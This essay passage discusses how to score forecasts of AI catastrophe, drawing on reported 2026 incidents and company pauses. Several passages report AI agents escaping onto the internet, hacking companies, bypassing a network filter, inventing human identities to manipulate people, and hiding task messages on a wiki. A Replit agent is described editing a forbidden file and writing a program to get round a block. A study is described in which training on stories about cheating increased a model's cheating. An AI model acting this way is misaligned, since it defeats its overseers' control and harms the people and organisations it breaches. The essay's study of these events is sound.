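For those events, the exaggerator's expected Brier score is worse by an average of 0.01²/3, or about 0.000033, per question. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.00058. The number of questions that gives the accurate forecaster a 95% chance of the better score is then roughly

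(1.645 × 0.00058 / 0.000033)² ≈ 800.

Only one question in a hundred concerns an event that rare, so a tournament that asked questions of every kind would need about 80,000 questions. A tournament that asked only about rare events, such as dam failures or the collapse of a particular bank, would need about 800 if the events were independent, which would be a lot of work but feasible.

A forecaster's record on rare events would show only how they handle small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine somebody with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because skill at forecasting elections doesn't transfer to aliens. Someone who estimates the risk of dam failures well may also know nothing useful about AI. A record of exaggerating rare dangers would be a good reason to distrust a high estimate of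 AI risk, but a clean record would be a much weaker reason to trust one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards high numbers, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 3%. Her best forecast is the average, about 1.5%, which is half the higher figure but 150 times the lower one. Given what she believes, the event has a 1.5% chance of happening, so the forecast isn't exaggerated, and a government deciding how to respond should use it.

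### Smaller harms with dates

We can learn something about a forecast of catastrophe before any catastrophe happens. The virology test and the trial with laboratory novices each settled a forecast within a few years. But measuring some of the steps doesn't determine the overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI gains some dangerous ability by 2030 and a 50% chance that the safeguards then fail. If reasonable people disagree about whether a failure would lead to catastrophe 1% or 50% of the time, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0.4% to 20%, even if the first two estimates are accurate.

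The questions that are easiest to score may also matter least. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters collectively put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. They agree with that forecast because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. For the same reason, they think the answer is of little use to policymakers.

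Actual harms are a better test of AI risk forecasts than exams, and some occurred in 2026. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents began escaping from OpenAI's systems onto the internet in May and were hacking other companies by July. Their September article, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviews the year since Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book of the same name. Probabilities published in 2025 for such an event can now be given a Brier score.

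The book's central warning, that everyone will die if anyone builds a superhuman AI, is harder to score. It has no date, and until somebody builds one, another year of survival is not evidence for or against it. The hacking incidents bear on it only if they were more likely under Yudkowsky and Soares's view than under rival views. If such incidents had a 60% chance of happening in 2026 under their view and a 20% chance under a rival view, someone who thought the two views equally likely should now have 75% confidence in theirs. But this calculation works only if both sides wrote down their numbers beforehand. Otherwise, believers can say they expected escaping agents all along, and sceptics can say they expected ordinary security failures.

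### When only survivors keep the records

Grace Kind's *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) describes two civilisations threatened by asteroids. One watches the sky and deflects any asteroid on a collision course, and the other does nothing. Both conclude that their policy works, because if an asteroid destroys the civilisation that did nothing, nobody there is left to reconsider. Neglect therefore looks more successful to the people who practise it than it is.

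Suppose 1,000 civilisations neglect a danger that has a 1% chance of destroying each of them every year. After a century, about 366 survive, all with perfect safety records. Their records would be the same if the yearly risk were one in a million. An outsider who could count how many of the 1,000 survived could tell the two risks apart. People disagree about whether a survivor can treat her own survival as evidence of safety, since she couldn't have observed the alternative.

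Despite its name, this paradox has the same practical effect as the preparedness paradox, because both make people prepare too little. But the neglectful civilisation could learn its real risk by studying old craters and small impacts, and it just doesn't look. The careful one keeps count of the asteroids it deflects, which is as good as the hydrologist's river gauge. The paradox also applies only to dangers that leave no witnesses. An AI-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the event in the biosecurity survey, would leave plenty of people to score the forecasts.

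Forecasters lose the usual incentive to report honestly about extinction, because no one would survive to score them. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 50% and publishes x. If people calculate her Brier score only when humanity survives, the score is x², and she does best by publishing 0%. The Brier score is then no longer proper, even though her forecast had no effect on the outcome. A forecaster who cares only about her reputation among survivors has the same incentive to report no risk.

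A bet can partly correct this if the money changes hands before the event. A sceptic could pay the forecaster 100 dollars now in return for a promise to repay 200 in 2031 if humanity has survived. Ignoring interest, she expects to break even if she believes the risk of extinction by then is 50%, and to lose money if she thinks it is lower. The bet therefore tests whether she believes her forecast, but it can't show whether the forecast is right.

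### Jurkovic's coin flip

A forecaster can answer the complaint about precautions by saying beforehand which ones would make her forecast inapplicable. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that this is possible for AI. Astronomers can easily do it for asteroids, by estimating the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no natural version of the future in which people develop AI without safety work.

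"If nobody does anything about safety" describes no realistic future. A forecaster can instead assume that ordinary safety work continues but that one specific, large change does not happen. Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, did this in an open letter he posted on X at Thanksgiving 2026. Inkhabar's *2027 में Covid से बड़ी तबाही!* reports in Hindi that, if there was no major slowdown, he compared the chance that humanity would die out or lose power before the end of 2030 to a coin flip.

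He also made several claims that people can check sooner. He expected that, without strict global rules, AI would begin to improve itself and might surpass the smartest humans as early as the start of 2027. He saw a 5 to 20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, and he advised his family to keep some cash and two weeks of food and water at home. *Worse than Covid?*, another Indian report, gives the chance as "around 20 per cent", omitting the lower end of his range. Inkhabar notes that these are his own guesses.

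| Claim | Settled by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may surpass the smartest humans early in 2027, without strict global rules | End of 2027 | No such AI, and no such rules |
| 5–20% chance that people can't celebrate the holidays | End of 2027 | Ordinary holidays, but only slightly |
| About 50% chance of extinction or loss of power, without a major slowdown | End of 2030 | People still in charge, and no major slowdown |
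| Most people unemployed within ten years | 2036 | Most people still in work |

Ordinary holidays in 2027 would hardly count against Jurkovic. A 5% forecast would score 0.0025 and a 20% forecast 0.04 (lower is better). An onlooker who had thought Jurkovic and a complete sceptic equally likely to be right would still give Jurkovic a 44% to 49% chance of being right.

If people are still in charge at the end of 2030 and nobody slowed down, his coin flip would score 0.25, and the same onlooker's confidence in him would drop to about a third. That is a real loss of credibility, but it isn't a refutation, since he gave this outcome a 50% chance himself. The coin flip is therefore easier to judge by how it changes before 2030. Suppose, purely for illustration, that his 50% came from an 80% chance that AI surpasses the smartest humans during 2027, a 60% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if it does,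 and a 10% chance if it doesn't:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

If 2027 ended without such an AI, he would have to cut his forecast to 10%. If he still said 50%, or moved both dates back by a year and did so again the following year, that would count against him more than any year that ended without the harm he predicted. If he wrote down the parts of his forecast in advance, he and others could check this.

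The condition also needs a definition. Jurkovic wrote his letter after OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work in August and September. He evidently didn't regard those pauses as a major slowdown, since his odds apply only without one. So if 2030 ends peacefully, he can't fairly give them as the reason. If governments impose a major slowdown, his coin-flip forecast counts neither for nor against him.

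### Did forecasts cause the pauses of 2026?

The pauses came soon after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

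In September OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they involved tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September. The Associated Press attributed it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts the company was responding to past events.

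Forecasts of AI escaping human control had been in print for years by July 2026. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September 2025. The companies had plenty of time to pause if these forecasts had been enough to make them do so.

Even so, forecasts did contribute to some of the accidents. Two happened during tests of hacking ability, which companies and governments run because people have warned about what AI might be able to do. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes another accident in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, where agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. Without the warnings there would have been fewer tests and perhaps fewer accidents in testing, but people would also have known less about the danger.

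Some precautions came before the harm. Anthropic found in March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack about as well as a nation state. In April it announced Project Glasswing, which Yudkowsky and colleagues describe as an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. On 7 August OpenAI restricted internal work on its unreleased Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). Both companies acted on a measured or suspected ability and a forecast of what people or agents might do with it. These are the best candidates for self-defeating AI forecasts in 2026, although OpenAI's decision was probably also influenced by the Hugging Face attack, which it had traced less than three weeks earlier.

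The calls for a general slowdown are harder to attribute. On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post in which he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (reproduced in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). The post was a warning and reported no new accident, and it had 169 million views within a week. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But on the day of Coxon's post, Moody was already connecting researchers' calls for a slowdown to the recent accidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to share messages about their tasks. Amodei's essay was also probably too long to have been written in three days. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an industry struggling to turn its own warnings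 into action, which fits an account in which the warnings had built up for years and the accidents gave them force.

This resembles the ozone treaty, where the 1974 forecast prepared governments and the hole measured in 1985 helped persuade them to act. Like the ozone hole, an accident has the advantage that nobody can prevent it by announcing it.

The pauses don't seem to have slowed AI much. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a group's claim in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. By early December, thezvi's blog post *AI #197* was reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The Random Archivist's satirical *We Did Warn You* cites an October Washington Post report that found little evidence of an industry-wide slowdown.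 It imagines Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman reminding the last survivors of the essays they had published in the autumn of 2026.

If 2027 passes without a disaster, people who warned of one can't give much of the credit to the pauses of 2026. Any claim of prevention requires a measure large enough to have prevented the harm, and pauses of a few weeks at two companies would be too small. Better security at those companies might be enough to prevent one particular harm, such as agents escaping during tests. Anyone who wants to claim that should name the security measures now and say which accidents they should stop.

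thezvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, a measure that might help to define a slowdown. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model has been trained only to predict text. Forecasters could agree, for example, that a major slowdown is a year in which perplexity falls less than half as fast as it did in 2025. This definition would miss progress from later stages of training, though. The AI Futures Project cites an Epoch AI estimate that one such stage would grow to about half of all training computation by 2026.

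### Can a warning bring on the harm?

Some people worry that AI warnings help cause the harm they predict. If a forecaster tells governments and investors that somebody will soon build a machine more powerful than any weapon, some of them will conclude that they should build it first. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by interesting people in the subject and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman had a motive to tease a critic, but he was also in a position to know why people had joined the field.

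A warning can raise the risk of catastrophe in one way and lower it in another, so its net effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the chance of a race between AI developers is 30% without a warning, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% with a race and 5% without one. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 9.5%. Suppose a warning raises the chance of a race to 50% but also makes developers more careful. If their care cuts both risks by 40%, to 12% and 3%, the overall risk falls to 7.5%. If it cuts them by only 10%, to 18% and 4.5%, the overall risk rises to about 11%.

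If a warning did start the race that led to disaster, its author would score well, as would the person who spread the rumour about Merton's bank. This is another reason not to treat accuracy as proof that publishing a forecast was wise. Forecasters can reduce the danger by being specific about what they want people to do. "Whoever builds this will control the world" encourages developers to race much more than "Whoever builds this will lose control of it", although a confident developer may think the second warning applies only to others.

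Another version of the worry is that a future AI might learn from published warnings that powerful AIs turn on people. Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, including stories in which machines do this. The AI Futures Project, whose own scenario includes an AI that turns on people, has replied at length.

The group mainly argues that the later stages of training matter more. After a model has learned to predict text, developers reward it for helpful and honest answers, and then for solving problems in subjects like programming. Anthropic's Claude 4 behaves much more like the assistant its developers trained than like science-fiction robots. The group expects the problem-solving stage to grow in importance and thinks the real danger comes from that stage. In its example, an agent from the software company Replit edited a file that users had told it to leave alone, because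 that was the easiest way to finish a task. When Replit blocked the agent's access, it wrote a separate program to get around the block, and then tried to persuade users to make the edit.

In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained one copy of a model on invented articles in which Claude often cheated on its tasks, and another on articles in which it never did. When they gave both copies a task where cheating was tempting, the first copy cheated more. The AI Futures Project replies that the researchers fed the model the articles in a concentrated form, which has a stronger effect than the same articles would have among billions of others. It adds that the cheating dropped sharply after every kind of later training that dealt with the model's behaviour. A slight excess remained in one condition, which the researchers didn't explain.

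These replies are convincing for situations that resemble the later training. One of the group's readers pointed out that a model might fall back on characters from the text it was first trained on when it meets a situation the later training didn't prepare it for. Seizing power from humans would surely be such a situation, and an experiment on everyday programming tasks can't rule out that a model would fall back on those characters then. The group also reports an expert's view that articles about a specific model, like Anthropic's, are riskier than general stories about AI, because a later model might take them as descriptions of itself.

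The group's most practical reply is that developers can leave such texts out of the training data. It argues that one more scenario adds almost nothing to the thousands of existing stories about dangerous machines, but may persuade many people to think about the subject. A developer can keep a forecast from its models while people go on reading it, whereas the hydrologist can't publish a bulletin for the council's engineers and keep it from the households. The group adds that if stories do shape AI behaviour, developers could also train models on a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people. But filtering does nothing to prevent a race, because the people who might start one would still read the forecasts.

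### Scoring forecasters by how well they predict each other

When no outcome will arrive in time, researchers can compare forecasters with each other. Under reciprocal scoring, each forecaster is rewarded for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The rationale is that forecasters who work hard and can't coordinate will most naturally converge on the truth. Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock discussed the method for questions that can't be resolved in time in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), and the 2022 extinction tournament used it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in some tests, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

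Reciprocal scoring also avoids the two main problems of scoring a warning. A forecaster can't improve her score by making the world more predictable, because the score doesn't depend on what happens. A no-action forecast is also as easy to grade as any other, since the other forecasters can estimate what would happen under a choice that nobody makes. The hydrologist's employer could use reciprocal scoring to check her 60% forecast even if the council is certain to raise the levee.

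Reciprocal scoring, which scores groups on how well they predict each other's median, works only if there is a truth that effort can bring people closer to. Suppose the actual risk of some AI catastrophe is 1%, but everybody has read the same three reports, which put it at 10%. Two groups predicting each other's median will both say 10% and receive perfect scores. A forecaster who works out that the risk is 1% and reports it will be 9 points away from the others. If the scorer squares the difference, she receives a penalty of 0.0081, so if she knows what the others think, she will do better by saying 10% too. Any other number would also get perfect scores if everyone expected it, just as a forecast of a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run could prove accurate in the newspaper example.

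Narayanan and Kapoor expect this problem to get worse. The 2022 tournament published its medians, and forecasters in later tournaments can all base their answers on them, with small adjustments for recent news. Their answers would then move closer together even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think forecasters share a bias towards high estimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. People who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment. Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error they share. These explanations are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict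 people's freedom. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it doesn't help establish whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

The forecasts that people have checked contain large shared errors in both directions. Forecasters expected AI to match top virologists years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory with AI's help. A forecaster whose estimate for the novices exactly matched the others' median would have had a perfect reciprocal score but missed the actual result by 22 percentage points.

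Tournament organisers could find some of these errors by including questions that will soon be answered. They could ask two groups who disagree about AI, and who haven't seen each other's forecasts, about both extinction and next year's laboratory trials, and reward them in the same way for both. After the trials, the organisers could check whether the groups' forecasts were more accurate where they agreed than where they differed. If not, there would be little reason to trust their agreement on extinction.
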